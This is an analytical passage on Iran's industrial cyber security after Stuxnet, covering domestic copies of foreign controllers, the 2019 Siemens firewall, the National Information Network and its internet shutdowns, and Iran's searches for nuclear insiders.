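Iranian media sometimes present repairs to foreign control systems as self-sufficiency. In 2021 the Shahid Tondgouyan petrochemical company at Mahshahr announced that Iranian experts had updated its American control system, made by Emerson, after Emerson refused support because of sanctions. BEDigest carried the report, from Iran's state broadcaster Press TV, under the headline *Iranian Experts Break Another US Monopoly in Petchem Industry*, although the plant still ran on an Emerson system. The system had been obsolete and had caused major production problems. The experts took a year to program the upgrade, and the company then shut down its production units one at a time to install it.

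Ahar's Ramona modules serve a similar purpose. A refinery with a control system from Yokogawa, a Japanese company, needs spare processor and input-output cards for decades. Ahar makes cards that fit, so the refinery can keep the rest of the system, including the engineering software and the screens. Another firm copied a German controller for industrial valves, and its managing director told ANA that a main reason was that sanctions stopped Iran from importing the original (*ANA's Iran Gains Self-Sufficiency in Production of Practical Electrical Controllers*, 2025).

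In all three cases the motive was to secure supply, which affects what engineers build. When they can't get a spare part, they want a copy that behaves exactly like the original, so that nothing else has to change. Operators worried about sabotage have reason to prefer a different design, with code that their own staff wrote and understand. Sanctions have pushed Iranian industry strongly towards copies, and so towards preserving foreign designs that its security officials distrust.

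Using an Iranian builder also does not necessarily make a plant more isolated. MAPNA's construction arm delivered the telecommunication part of a national electricity grid management project that links more than 500 substations and centres. According to MAPNA MD1's *Final Delivery of the Telecommunication Component of the National Dispatching Project to the Client*, the network follows passive defence policies and was the power industry's first information technology project to use internet-type protocols. Such a network does not put the substations on the public internet, but it gives an intruder who gets inside many more places to go, regardless of who made the switches.

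### The firewall of May 2019

The best evidence that Siemens equipment remained in Iran comes from a minister's statements about a firewall to protect it. On Thursday 16 May 2019, Mohammad Javad Azari-Jahromi, the communications minister, said that Iranian university scientists had developed and successfully tested a firewall for industrial automation systems, which would neutralise sabotage "such as that caused by Stuxnet in power networks". IRNA (2019), the state news agency, reported that it had yet to be installed in vital national infrastructure. On Sunday 19 May, the minister told reporters that it was "currently installed on all industrial control systems operating under the Siemens brand" and would soon work with every other brand in the country, according to Mehr News' *Indigenous firewall installed on industrial control systems*.

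Three days is not long enough to fit a new device to every Siemens system in a large country. Installation may have begun before the test was announced, or the minister may have meant that the firewall was compatible with all Siemens systems. "All" would also require a complete inventory, including controllers that had come in through smugglers. He gave no number of sites. AP's *Iran says it has successfully tested new firewall* notes that he attributed the design to Iranian students without further details, and Radio Farda's *Minister Claims Iran Has Developed A Cyber-Defense Shield* recalls that Iran had announced plans for the test several times before. (Radio Farda is a Persian-language broadcaster funded by the United States.)

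The minister also had a political reason to announce good news. He was responsible for Iran's telecommunications networks, and Reuters (2019) reported that Iran had accused Israel of a cyber attack on them the previous November. In the same Sunday speech, he claimed that Iran had stopped more than 33 million cyber attacks in a year, a figure reported in Iran News' *Over 33m Cyber Attacks on National Network Thwarted*. Jalali had put the number of attacks on Iranian computers at up to 50,000 a year, according to Radio Farda. The two men must have been counting different things, and neither total helps in judging whether the firewall worked.

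Still, the basic idea is sound. An ordinary firewall decides which network traffic to let through mainly by sender, receiver and type of connection. This is too crude for a plant, where the same computer may use the same connection to read a temperature and to replace the controller's code. *SCADAWall* (Li, Guo and colleagues, 2018) explains that a firewall for SCADA systems usually has to look deeper into the messages. Azari-Jahromi's comment that the Iranian product can "recognize the given commands" suggests that it does this. The German firm Traeger sells such a firewall for Siemens controllers and advertises it in *S7-Firewall* as protection against Stuxnet.

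Suppose engineers at a plant like Natanz put a filter of this kind between the controllers and the plant's network, and allow new code only during approved maintenance. An intruder who has taken over an office computer can then no longer reprogram a controller at other times. The filter can also refuse commands from any computer not on its list. Both restrictions would make the plant considerably safer from network attacks.

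Stuxnet would be harder for the filter to catch, because it travelled with an authorised engineer. If the engineer plugs a laptop straight into the controller, the traffic bypasses the filter. If the laptop is connected through the filter during approved maintenance, the filter receives a permitted command from a permitted computer, but the code sent with it includes the worm's additions. To detect them, the filter would have to compare the code with a trusted copy, which someone would need to prepare on a clean machine and update after every legitimate change.

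Once malicious code is inside the controller, a filter on the network side can do very little. Commands to close valves or speed up motors don't pass through the filter, because they leave from the other side of the controller. False readings sent to the operators' screens do pass through it, but they have the same form as true ones. A hidden function in the controller's firmware would also still run, although the filter might block a signal meant to trigger it. The firewall was therefore probably more useful against ordinary hackers than against the worm mentioned in the minister's announcement.

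Iran's firewall for Siemens control systems, whatever its quality, is evidence that the country still used them. The government chose Siemens as the first brand to protect eight years after Jalali accused the company of helping the enemy, presumably because so many important plants used its equipment. The promise to extend the firewall to other brands suggests that Iran expected to keep a mixture of control systems for years.

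### Parts that still come through middlemen

Court cases show the same dependence on foreign suppliers for the machinery that control systems run. From 2013 to 2017, Mahin Mojtahedzadeh, an Iranian national, arranged for companies in Canada and Germany to buy more than $3 million of gas turbine parts from two firms in New York State and send them to Iran (Cropley, 2019, *Turbine Parts Illegally Exported From Saratoga County to Iran*). She pleaded guilty, and an American court sentenced her to the 443 days she had already spent in jail (U.S. Department of Justice, *Iranian Export Company Executive Sentenced for Violating U.S. Sanctions Against Iran*). Olaf Tepper, founder of the German company Energy Republic, received 24 months for his part (Iran Watch, *Iranian Export Company Executive Pleads Guilty to Violating U.S. Sanctions Against Iran*).

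The case shows that Iranian buyers still needed American turbine parts during the decade in which MAPNA says it came to own its technology. It does not prove that Iran's turbine controls are foreign, because the parts were not controllers.

Two other prosecutions concern electronics and industrial goods. A man named Behroozian ran a computer-parts supplier in Ohio that had no shopfront or American customers and seldom exported computer parts. It mainly sent industrial equipment to the United Arab Emirates for onward shipment to Iran, according to the U.S. Department of Justice. The department also said that an American citizen named Kashani conspired to supply American goods and technology to users in Iran, including the central bank. These cases show that Iranian buyers kept relying on the kind of middlemen who expose them to sabotage, but not how much Iran imports this way, because prosecutions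 reveal only the shipments that investigators found.

### The plan to remove American software

Engineering software and operator screens also need an operating system. In 2013, Dehqan unveiled one that was supposed to make Windows and other foreign systems unnecessary in critical infrastructure. On 6 December 2026, Majid Javadani, deputy director for planning, support and human resources at the National Cyberspace Center, announced that the centre, which serves the Supreme Council of Cyberspace, would replace Windows and other American products.

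*Ctrl+Alt+Delete для Америки* (Antipov, 2026), an article on the Russian security site SecurityLab, reports that the first stage of the move away from Windows covers only the work computers of the centre's own staff. Javadani did not name the new operating system, set a deadline or say when other government bodies would have to follow. The reported plan does not include industrial controllers. Iran's own cyber policy centre had therefore only just begun to remove Windows sixteen years after Stuxnet was discovered.

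Other parts of the plan are more specific. The centre is physically separating its internal network from outside resources and installing special terminals to move information between protected segments. It is also setting up monitoring centres, testing its defences by trying to break in, requiring more than one proof of identity at login, and running several antivirus engines to avoid relying on one supplier. Antipov reports that some of this work is complete. These measures would help whether or not the computers ran Windows. The transfer terminals are especially relevant because they guard the kind of crossing that Stuxnet used.

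Iran has tried to replace Windows before. Antipov describes two Iranian Linux-based systems, Sharif Linux and Zamin, neither of which became standard in government offices. Switching is hard because offices have built up years of accounting programs, document systems and printers that depend on Windows. Industrial plants often have less choice, because the maker of a control system decides which operating system its engineering software supports. A refinery that keeps its Siemens or Emerson controllers can't simply move their software to an Iranian system.

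Critics of the plan doubt that Iran has the people to carry it out. The Jerusalem Post's *Iran's plans to replace US products from cyberspace center delusion* quotes Filterbaan, an Iranian digital rights group, which called the plan a "security delusion" that would replace standard systems with unpatched domestic ones full of undiscovered flaws. The security analyst Roger MacMillan told the newspaper that Iran has understandable reasons to distrust American software, but that "independence is easier to announce than to build". He thinks a domestic system is safer only if skilled people test it, fix its faults quickly and support it for years.

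Many of those people are leaving. In 2023 the director of Iran's Migration Observatory warned that 67 per cent of employees in the high-tech industry were at some stage of emigrating. That figure includes people who had only begun the process, and the Israeli newspaper that reported it has no reason to present an Iranian plan favourably. But the warning came from an Iranian research body, and in September 2026 Iranian professors threatened to strike over unpaid salaries. An operating system needs repairs for as long as anyone uses it, and a turbine controller may stay in service for decades, so launching a product cannot make up for losing engineers.

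### Does domestic equipment make a plant safer?

The main security argument for domestic equipment is that an attacker can't easily buy it. Anyone can buy a Siemens controller and look for weaknesses. Researchers at the Technion, an Israeli university, did this openly. They took control of Siemens's new controllers, which the university describes as among the most secure in the world, by breaking the protocol that protects their communications. To study a rare Iranian controller, a foreign intelligence service would first have to obtain one, along with its engineering software and documentation.

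Iran-linked hackers have also exploited the easy availability of standard equipment. *Iranian-Affiliated Cyber Actors Exploit Programmable Logic Controllers Across US Critical Infrastructure* (2026), by the FBI, CISA, NSA and others, reports that they disrupted controllers in American water, energy and local government facilities from at least March 2026. They used the manufacturers' own programming software to connect to controllers exposed on the internet, and at one site loaded a project file that overrode the instructions for keeping the process within safe limits. *Riasztás ipari vezérlőrendszereket érintő kampányról* (2026), by Hungary's cyber security institute, NBSZ NKI, stresses that the attacks relied mainly on exposed devices and poor access control rather than sophisticated flaws. The campaign is evidence of Iranian skill with foreign equipment, but it doesn't show whether Iran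 can manufacture its own.

However, a product's rarity protects it less than it seems to. Anyone can read in Ahar's project list which of its systems controls which unit at dozens of Iranian sites. If the company that claims a large share of the Russian market is telling the truth, an attacker could get its product by bribing or robbing a Russian customer. An attacker can also attack the maker, as Stuxnet's creators did when they infected automation firms in Isfahan. If a few domestic firms supply most of a country's plants, each firm's engineers and computers become a more valuable target.

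Domestic products are also less tested. Siemens changed the protocol on its controllers after earlier work by the same Technion group. Research that exposes flaws improves a widely used product over time, but a product that few outsiders see doesn't get this scrutiny. Its flaws may stay undiscovered, or an attacker may find them first. Iranian firms could invite outside testers, but the secrecy that makes a product hard to study also discourages this.

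Copying a foreign device can also copy its flaws. An Iranian engineer who writes new firmware may avoid mistakes in the original firmware, but a compatible module has to reproduce any flaw in the way the devices communicate, or it won't work with the rest of the system. The foreign maker may later fix its own product, but the Iranian copy doesn't get that update. Ahar's Yokogawa modules and the copied German valve controller could both have this problem, though no public evidence shows that they do.

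The case for domestic production is therefore clearest for turbine controls and similar products where an Iranian firm designs the whole controller, writes its firmware and keeps the staff to maintain it. A foreign maker then cannot withhold support or hide something in the code. Domestic production offers much less protection when the firm copies one card of a foreign system or builds with chips from an unknown middleman, and none against a contractor's infected laptop.

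## What is the National Information Network, and does it protect strategic plants?

Iranian-made controllers would not by themselves stop a foreign hacker from connecting to a plant. To prevent such connections, Iran has relied partly on the National Information Network (NIN), a domestic network that reaches the global internet only through state-controlled gateways. It carries the traffic of banks, shops, schools and government offices. Officials describe it as a defence against foreign attack, while critics see it mainly as a tool of censorship.

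### An idea older than Stuxnet

The communications ministry developed the idea in 2005, five years before Stuxnet's discovery, so the project did not begin as a response to the worm. ARTICLE 19 (2016), a free-expression group based in London, dates the authorities' discussions from 2006. Building began around 2013, although Doug Madory, an analyst at the American network-monitoring company Kentik, says in *From Stealth Blackout to Whitelisting* (2026) that he found an early version at work in 2012. The government opened the first phase in August 2016.

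Stuxnet may still have helped the project win support. Article 46 of Iran's development plan for 2011 to 2015 defined the network and took effect nine months after the worm's discovery. Center for Human Rights in Iran's *The National Information Network (National Internet)* quotes it as requiring data centres "completely undetectable and impenetrable by foreign sources", along with private, secure networks. A public data centre can't be undetectable, because its users have to find it, but the wording shows how much the drafters feared foreign intrusion.

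The Supreme Council of Cyberspace has defined the network more modestly, as switches, routers and data centres that keep data requests inside the country and provide secure private networks. Both definitions put security and domestic routing first. Neither mentions censorship or industrial control systems.

Officials were more open about censorship in other statements. Reza Taghipour, communications minister from 2009 to 2012, said that isolating "the clean Internet from the unclean portion" would make it impossible to use the internet for "unethical and dirty businesses". ARTICLE 19's *Tightening the Net* opens with this remark. The group, which campaigns against censorship, expected the authorities to filter the network by political, cultural and religious criteria and to monitor its users.

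A gateway that can block a hacker's connection can also block a newspaper's website, so the network's design is weak evidence of whether the government cares more about security or censorship. The occasions when it has cut off people's internet access are better evidence.

The network is also unfinished. The 2011–2015 plan called for completion by March 2016, but only the first phase opened that year, and a later development plan gave the ministry another five years to bring the network to 99 per cent.

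### How traffic gets in and out

When someone in Tehran opens an Iranian-owned website, the data may come from a server in Germany. The designers of the National Information Network wanted to keep such traffic inside Iran. Companies must use Iranian data centres, and Iranian internet providers exchange traffic at points within the country. If the foreign links go down, a bank and its customers should still be able to reach each other.

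In 2012 Madory and the researcher Collin Anderson used servers inside Iran to map the early network. They found Iranian providers exchanging traffic for addresses that begin with 10. Internet standards reserve these addresses for private use, and routers on the public internet don't carry traffic to them. Many companies use them inside their offices, but Iran had extended their use across the whole country.

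A computer that has only a private address cannot receive a connection that starts abroad. It may still be able to start one itself, if equipment at the edge of the network swaps the private address for a public one on the way out. This matters for security because malicious software often connects outwards from an infected computer to fetch instructions or send back stolen files.

Two organisations connect Iran to the global internet. The Institute for Research in Fundamental Sciences (IPM) set up the country's first internet connection in the 1990s and mainly serves universities. The state-owned Telecommunication Infrastructure Company (TIC) carries the vast majority of Iran's international traffic, and the commercial and mobile operators depend on it.

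Networks use the Border Gateway Protocol (BGP) to announce which addresses they can deliver traffic to. These announcements pass from network to network, so routers worldwide send traffic for Iranian addresses towards TIC. If TIC withdraws the announcements, the addresses disappear from foreign routing tables and foreign routers have no path to them. TIC can also leave the announcements in place and discard the traffic when it arrives. The addresses then stay in the routing tables, but data sent to them gets no answer.

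Iran withdrew many of its routes during its 2019 internet shutdown but has since relied mostly on discarding traffic. *A Multi-Perspective Study of the Internet Shutdown in Iran* (Sadeghi Jahromi and Jaskolka, 2026) compared routing records from several shutdowns. In 2019 the share of Iran's address blocks visible to the world fell from 85.1 to 54.7 per cent, a loss of about 440 blocks. During the shutdowns of 2022 and 2026 it stayed between 80 and 88 per cent.

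Madory explains that keeping the routes up allows the authorities to discard most people's traffic at the gateway while letting approved users through. Had they withdrawn all their routes, as Egypt did in January 2011, nobody in the country could have used the global internet.

To limit international access to approved users, the state needs to know who is using which connection. Iranians already have to give an identity number and a telephone number to get online. *Iran's January 2026 Internet Shutdown* (Aceto, Persico and Pescapè, 2026) reports that a pilot scheme at the Tehran Chamber of Commerce in January 2026 also required applicants for international access to prove their identity in person, register a fixed internet address and sign a pledge not to misuse the connection. A fixed address lets the gateway recognise an approved user's traffic and lets the authorities trace it to a named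 person.

The network's own switches and routers were partly foreign. Around the new year of 2019, Tasnim reported that the network had dropped Cisco after a high-profile cyber attack, to improve security and become independent of foreign technology. But if Fars was right about the equipment failures at Isfahan in April 2026, Cisco devices were still in use in Iran then. Both reports could be true, because an operator can replace the large routers at the core of a network and leave thousands of smaller devices in place in offices and local exchanges.

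### What the shutdowns reveal

| Shutdown | Occasion | Length | Main method | Domestic network |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| November 2019 | Protests over fuel prices | 6 days to almost two weeks | Some routes withdrawn, other traffic blocked | Partly available |
| June 2025 | War with Israel | One to two weeks | Filtering at the gateway | Selected services available |
| January 2026 | Nationwide protests | 10 to 20 days | Traffic discarded at the gateway | Reported cut at first |
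| February to May 2026 | War with the United States and Israel | 86 to 88 days | Traffic discarded at the gateway | Slow, but available for daily tasks |

The lengths vary because observers disagree about when a shutdown ends. For the January 2026 shutdown, Aceto and colleagues count about ten days, up to the first signs of recovery. Sadeghi Jahromi and Jaskolka count 17 days, and SBS (2026), an Australian broadcaster, gives 20.

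Over these years the authorities learned to block more precisely. In September 2022, during protests over the death of Mahsa Amini, they cut mobile networks at night and left fixed lines running, which limited the damage to the economy. These nightly cuts totaled roughly 100 hours, according to Aceto and colleagues.

In June 2025 the Iranian authorities went further, cutting the country's international traffic by about 90 per cent without withdrawing the routes. Filterwatch (2025), a project of a US-based human rights group, called this a "stealth blackout" because Iran still looked connected to anyone who monitored only the routing announcements. The government said it was protecting the country against Israeli cyber attacks.

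The shutdown of 8 January 2026 took about seven hours. At 11:42 UTC, TIC began withdrawing its routes for IPv6, a newer system of addresses that accounts for less than 1 per cent of the traffic into Iran. Ordinary traffic started to fall at 16:30 and had almost stopped by 18:45. At 19:00, TIC disconnected from some of its foreign carriers, including the Russian state company Rostelecom. Even then, about 98 per cent of Iran's ordinary routes were still up. Madory found that IPM's separate link briefly brought the universities back online the next day.

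Aceto and colleagues report that the authorities at first also cut the domestic network, landlines and the special SIM cards that give some people fuller access. Madory describes "extended disruptions" to domestic services, a slightly weaker claim. Both accounts depend on reports from people in Iran, many of them collected by human rights groups, because researchers abroad can measure only the country's links with the outside world.

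When the authorities restored service in late January, they allowed only approved services. These included Google search, Gmail, ChatGPT, the software site GitHub and the main app stores, but WhatsApp was now blocked. Traffic reached only about a quarter of its earlier level.

The second shutdown of the year began on 28 February, the day the United States and Israel attacked. The monitoring group NetBlocks measured connectivity at about 4 per cent of normal, and a day later another monitor, Whisper, measured about 1 per cent. Connectivity stayed near that level for weeks. This time the domestic network kept working for tasks such as shopping, ride-hailing and education, according to an AFP report carried by Channels TV.

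The shutdown ended on 26 May on the orders of President Masoud Pezeshkian. According to the Washington Examiner's *Iran begins lifting internet blockade after historic blackout* (2026), NetBlocks counted 88 days (2,093 hours) of near-total isolation. Sadeghi Jahromi and Jaskolka count 86 days because their measurements show the full collapse on 1 March.

Service did not return to normal. Two days after the restoration, connectivity was at about 86 per cent of its earlier level but traffic was at only 40 per cent, according to OPB's *Iranians are back online after a monthslong shutdown but face heavy restrictions* (2026). Most devices could connect again, but people were moving less than half as much data as before. In June, ACLED's *Has Iran really restored internet access?* (2026) concluded that Iran had not, citing very slow connections and continued blocking of many platforms, although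 the Iranian authorities were by then saying that access had been fully restored.

Aceto and colleagues point out that most of the groups that monitor Iran's internet are American and that many receive US government money. This gives Iranian officials a reason to dismiss them. But the groups use different methods, including routing records, traffic counts and test connections, and largely agree on when the shutdowns began and how severe they were.

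Counting the machines that respond from Iranian addresses is a less reliable way to measure how well connected the country is. Internet-wide scans found about 3.3 million after each restoration in 2026, compared with 935,000 before the shutdowns. Sadeghi Jahromi and Jaskolka traced most of the increase to a device at Iran's gateway that forges replies, even from addresses that no computer can have.

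The January shutdown is the clearest evidence of the censorship motive. The domestic network is meant to keep Iran running when it loses its foreign links, so cutting it makes little sense as protection against hackers abroad. An operator might cut it to contain a spreading worm, but the state cut it while suppressing a protest movement with great violence. Cutting domestic calls and messages stopped people from organising and from telling one another what was happening.

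Defence is a more believable reason for the two wartime shutdowns. Cutting foreign connections removes some of an enemy's options, and Iran had good reason to expect cyber attacks. But defence does not fully explain the shutdowns, because Iran was already limiting internet access to an approved list when the 2026 war began, and the shutdown continued for weeks after a ceasefire took hold in April.

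### What the blackout cost

Sattar Hashemi, the communications minister, put the cost of the shutdown to the economy at $35.7 million a day. Over the 48 days from 28 February to 16 April, that comes to about $1.7 billion, close to the published estimate of $1.8 billion up to that date. The two totals may be close only because both rest on similar assumptions about the daily loss.

At the same rate, the 88 days would have cost about $3.1 billion, and the 20 days in January another $0.7 billion. The true cost was probably higher. A separate estimate from April put the direct cost at $30 million to $40 million a day, close to the minister's figure, but the total including indirect losses at $70 million to $80 million a day. At that rate, the 88 days would have cost between $6.2 billion and $7 billion. All of these figures are rough, and the war would have damaged trade even with a working internet.

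By the minister's figure, the blackout cost more in six days than the roughly $200 million the government allocated to the network's infrastructure and content in its 2017–18 budget.

The domestic network reduced these losses to some extent, since people could still shop and order taxis. The human rights specialist Amir Rashidi argues that the network's political function is to make shutdowns cheaper for the authorities, and so make them more willing to order one. Judging by the sums lost, shutdowns are still very expensive, but the government seems willing to bear the expense for months.

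### Access by permission

Iran has been moving towards giving people different levels of internet access depending on who they are. In July 2025 the Supreme Council of Cyberspace approved a bylaw that gives fuller access to selected businesses, journalists and professionals. In *Iran Passes Bylaw Expanding Censorship with Tiered Internet Policy*, Shahrzad (2025), who writes for the exile outlet Radio Zamaneh, reports that the government did not publish the bylaw's full text. Critics quoted in the article call the result a "caste-based" internet.

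The vote came three weeks after the war with Israel, and supporters justified the bylaw partly on security grounds. The war may have sped up the plan, but it did not prompt it. In February, four months before the war, the council had already approved the committee that would run the scheme, according to *Iran Moves Toward Tiered Internet Access* (2025) by NIAC, an Iranian-American advocacy group in Washington.

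A bill now before parliament would extend this control. Lawmakers received the draft on 26 August 2026, according to *Iran pojačava kontrolu nad internetom novim zakonom*, Sharifi's report for the US-funded broadcaster RFE/RL. The draft revises an earlier bill that parliament dropped after public criticism. The new bill would transfer control of the gateways to the Supreme Council of Cyberspace, whose members the Supreme Leader chooses.

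*Iran Democracy Monitor No. 256* (O'Neil and Khan, 2026), a bulletin from a Washington think tank, adds that the bill would require internet providers to verify their users' identities or pay fines, and foreign platforms to have an office in Iran. The bill also needs the approval of the Supreme Leader, Mojtaba Khamenei. It was still before parliament on 21 November, according to Iran International's *Iran's internet bill targets anonymity by tying accounts to real identities* (2026).

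Identity checks help the state find Iranians who post things it dislikes, but they do much less against foreign spies. An attacker who takes over a verified user's computer can pass through the gateway as that user, and the list of people with fuller access also shows which computers are worth attacking. Engineering contractors might well apply for fuller access, because they need manuals and software from abroad. The attackers behind Stuxnet targeted firms of this kind to get into Natanz.

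### What the network does for a plant

An air gap separates a plant's computers from every outside network, including the national one. The NIN only separates Iran from the rest of the world, so all of the country's roughly 90 million people are on the same side of its gateway. An attacker who controls one computer in Iran, through a recruit, a stolen password or an infected memory stick, is already past that gateway.

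The network has a separate part for government users. If strategic plants connect only to that part, and its operators keep it strictly separate, it would protect them better than the national gateways do. But many offices and people would still share it.

The network mainly benefits sites that have no air gap. The Iran-linked hackers who disrupted American water and energy facilities in 2026 connected over the internet to controllers that anyone could reach. An Iranian waterworks controller that has only a private address is safe from such direct connections from abroad, even if its owner has never changed the default password. This is a considerable improvement for small utilities and factories that cannot afford specialists.

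A plant like Natanz gains less because it already had no internet connection. The gateways might protect it indirectly, by making it harder to infect the plant's contractors from abroad or by blocking an infected computer's messages to a foreign server. But Stuxnet's sabotage code could start without any message from abroad.

Even at its strictest, the 2026 blackout did not cut every connection. Sadeghi Jahromi and Jaskolka examined which Iranian machines were still visible from abroad between 22 March and 6 April, when the number had fallen to about 1 per cent of its usual level. They included about 2,500 in the core network of the mobile operator MCCI, more than 700 on the state's telecommunications backbone and 186 belonging to TIC's own gateway. These machines may have been well defended, but the blackout still cut off households more completely than it cut off the equipment that runs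 the network, and that equipment is a much more attractive target for a foreign intelligence service.

Some traffic also bypasses the gateways through smuggled terminals for Starlink, the American satellite internet service, which has operated in Iran without a licence for more than three years. If someone connects a computer to both a Starlink terminal and the national network, an attacker who takes over that computer has a route that TIC cannot block. The authorities have jammed the service and seized equipment, but each internet shutdown gives people another reason to want a terminal.

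A national network doesn't stop an engineer from carrying an infected laptop into a plant, and it can't detect explosives in a centrifuge platform or a weakness in a power supply. At most, the gateway could block a signal from abroad meant to trigger hidden code, but code with a timer doesn't need a signal.

The network also creates a weakness by concentrating Iran's connections in a few places. When the authorities deliberately shut down connections in January 2026, the number of visible machines fell by 98.7 per cent at the state telecoms companies, 95.5 per cent at commercial providers and 94.4 per cent at mobile operators. These companies run separate networks, but the networks failed together because they all depend on TIC. An enemy could cause a similar shutdown by taking control of TIC's equipment or bombing its main sites, and so could an engineer by making a serious mistake. IPM's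 link is technically independent, but it mainly serves universities and could hardly carry the whole country's traffic.

Long isolation can weaken a plant's defences too. Iranian industry still runs a lot of foreign software, whose makers release security patches online. During the 88 days, engineers without approved access would have struggled to get those patches or read foreign researchers' warnings. Iran's computer emergency team had relied on such research to understand Stuxnet.

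A plant's own isolation therefore has to work whatever happens to the national network. Operators of systems that span the country, such as the electricity grid's management network, have to keep their sites connected. They need lines that don't depend on the public network, or a shutdown ordered by their own government could cut them off from the equipment they control.

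## How has Iran searched for insiders?

An insider is someone with authorised access who helps an adversary, knowingly or not. Domestic networks and Iranian-made controllers cannot stop such a person. Since 2010 Iran has interviewed its nuclear staff, limited what they can see, arrested people it called spies, broadcast confessions and hanged some of the accused. It has seldom published evidence that outsiders could check. Most of what is known comes from the security services that made the arrests, former prisoners, and exile media and human rights groups that oppose the government's methods.

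### The agencies that hunt for spies

Iran has more than a dozen intelligence agencies, and many have a branch for catching infiltrators in their own ranks, according to the United States Institute of Peace's *Profiles*. The Intelligence Ministry had about 30,000 officers and staff in 2019, by a Pentagon estimate. Its main rival is the Revolutionary Guards' Intelligence Organization, which gained its present status after the mass protests of 2009, which the Guards blamed the ministry for failing to contain. The two are officially required to cooperate, but they have long competed for power.

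The nuclear programme also has its own protection force, Oghab 2 ("Eagle 2"). The Guards reportedly created it in 2005 to protect nuclear staff and equipment, and it grew in 2008 because of concern about assassinations. A Library of Congress report put its strength at up to 10,000 in 2012. Little else is known about it, though it may answer to both the Guards and the ministry.

In March 2022 IRNA named another body, the Guards' Nuclear Command. Shafaq News' *IRGC forms a new nuclear command center* (2022) calls this the first official confirmation of the command, which Jalali of the Passive Defense Organization had announced earlier that year after several acts of sabotage. How the command relates to Oghab 2 is unclear.

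IRNA mentioned the command in a report about arrests connected with Fordow, an enrichment plant built into a mountain. State television said an Israeli officer had first contacted a neighbour of a Fordow employee, then used cash and digital currency to recruit them both. The Guards watched the group and broke it up before it could act, according to Iran International's *Iran Says It Broke Up Israeli Sabotage Group, Made Arrests* (2022). The broadcast did not give the number of arrests. If the story is true, a search limited to the plant's staff would have missed the neighbour.

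Rivalry between the services has left gaps in the search for insiders. In November 2020 a remote-controlled machine gun killed Mohsen Fakhrizadeh, Iran's most prominent nuclear scientist. The intelligence minister, Mahmoud Alavi, claimed he had warned security forces two months earlier of a plot at that exact spot. BBC News' *Israel's Mossad suspected of high-level Iran penetration* quotes him as saying that the planner belonged to the armed forces, where his ministry could not carry out intelligence operations. Media linked to the Guards blamed Alavi. He was defending his record and may have exaggerated the warning, but a civilian service that cannot investigate soldiers cannot look for insiders among the Guards who protect the nuclear programme.

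The services have even disagreed in public about who is a spy. In October 2017 the judiciary announced a five-year prison sentence for Abdolrasoul Dorri Esfahani, an Iranian-Canadian who had represented Iran's central bank at the nuclear negotiations. The Intelligence Ministry denied that he was a spy. The Middle East Institute, a Washington think tank, saw the dispute that followed as a sign of how bitter the conflict between the agencies had become.

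Foreign services may also have recruited some of the people who were supposed to catch spies. BBC News reports that a Revolutionary Court secretly convicted the Intelligence Ministry's head of counter-intelligence against Israel, and that Iran executed him without publicity. In 2021 former president Ahmadinejad said that the most senior officer responsible for confronting Israeli plots had been an Israeli agent. Ahmadinejad's account is hard to rely on, because the New York Times reported in July 2026 that Mossad had spent about three years, from around 2022, cultivating him as an asset. His office called the reports a fabrication.

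### The "nuclear spies" of October 2010

On 2 October 2010, a few months after Stuxnet's discovery, the intelligence minister Heydar Moslehi announced the arrest of several "nuclear spies". SpaceWar's *Iran arrests 'spies' aiming to derail atomic work* (2010), an AFP dispatch, says they were working to derail the nuclear programme through cyberspace. Arab News' *Intelligence chief says Iran able to fight computer worm* (2010), an Associated Press report, notes that the arrests may have had nothing to do with the worm. Moslehi did not say how many people his ministry had arrested, or when. They could have been real spies, engineers who had unknowingly carried the worm on their laptops, or people with no connection to spying or the worm.

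A week later Salehi, the nuclear chief, admitted that some of his staff had leaked information after Western intelligence services lured them with offers of study and better jobs abroad. The Independent called this the first public statement that nuclear personnel had engaged in espionage. Salehi's predecessor had said only that foreigners had approached some scientists, who had refused.

*Iran acknowledges Western spies got inside its nuclear program* (Daragahi, 2010) reports that the leaks concerned the agency's commercial affairs and international purchases. This information is especially useful for supply-chain sabotage, because a foreign service that wants to tamper with a shipment of power supplies needs to know what Iran has ordered and which middleman is handling it.

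Salehi also said that, in response to the leaks, his agency's security department now interviewed staff regularly and had given them a pamphlet on espionage techniques. He said employees who once had easy access to information could now see much less of it. The Iran Times adds that Salehi promised experts the best available salaries, living conditions and educational opportunities. In SpaceWar's *Iran halts Western spying on its nuke plants* (2010), he credits the improvement to winning engineers' trust and addressing their concerns.

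He had strong reasons to present the problem as solved, and his claim that leaks had become "almost impossible" was far too confident if Iran's later accusations against its own staff are true. But the measures were sensible, because restricting access limits the damage any one agent can do, even if nobody identifies the agent, and better pay weakens one common motive for spying.

Arrests continued, but reports of them contained little more detail than Moslehi had given. WRVO (2013), an American public radio station, relays an Associated Press report about alleged nuclear sabotage. *Iran Arrests 'Spies' Near Bushehr Nuclear Plant* (2014) covers arrests in Bushehr province, where Iran's nuclear power station is located. The New Region's *Iran executes alleged Mossad agent* (2025) gives a total for the June 2025 war with Israel. The table includes these reports, the Fordow case, and two announcements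 that the United States Institute of Peace lists.

| Date | People Iran said it had arrested | Alleged employer |
|---|---|---|
| 2011 | 30, with 42 others identified | CIA |
| October 2013 | Four, over alleged sabotage | "Hostile countries" |
| October 2014 | Several, in Bushehr province | Unnamed foreign services |
| July 2019 | 17, some of them in the nuclear sector | CIA |
| March 2022 | An unstated number, over Fordow | Israel |
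| June 2025 | More than 700 | Israel |

Iran arrested more than 700 people during the 12-day war. That is nearly 60 a day, too many for investigators to build a careful case against each person in that time. They may have been working from lists they had prepared earlier, and they may also have been arresting people on thin suspicion.

### Confessions to killing scientists

Between 2010 and 2012, attackers in Tehran killed five Iranian scientists, four of whom had worked in the nuclear programme. The first, physicist Massoud Ali-Mohammadi, died in January 2010 when a motorcycle packed with explosives blew up as he walked past. A year later, state television broadcast a confession by Majid Jamali Fashi, a young athlete. The government claimed that Mossad had trained him and paid him $120,000 for the killing, according to ABC News' *Iran Hangs 'Israeli Spy' for Nuclear Scientist Assassination*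 (2012). His trial in August 2011 lasted less than a week, as *Iranian Court Sentences Man To Death For Physicist's Killing* (2011) reports. Iran hanged him on 15 May 2012.

Fashi may really have worked for Israel. Israel National News cites a Time magazine report that Western intelligence officials had confirmed his cell existed and called his confession genuine. The Israeli journalist Yossi Melman, whom PBS (2012) quotes, disagreed, arguing that Mossad would never share its methods and bombs with foreign freelancers, so Fashi could not have been the killer. The officials were anonymous, and Melman was reasoning from how he believed Mossad works, so neither account is conclusive.

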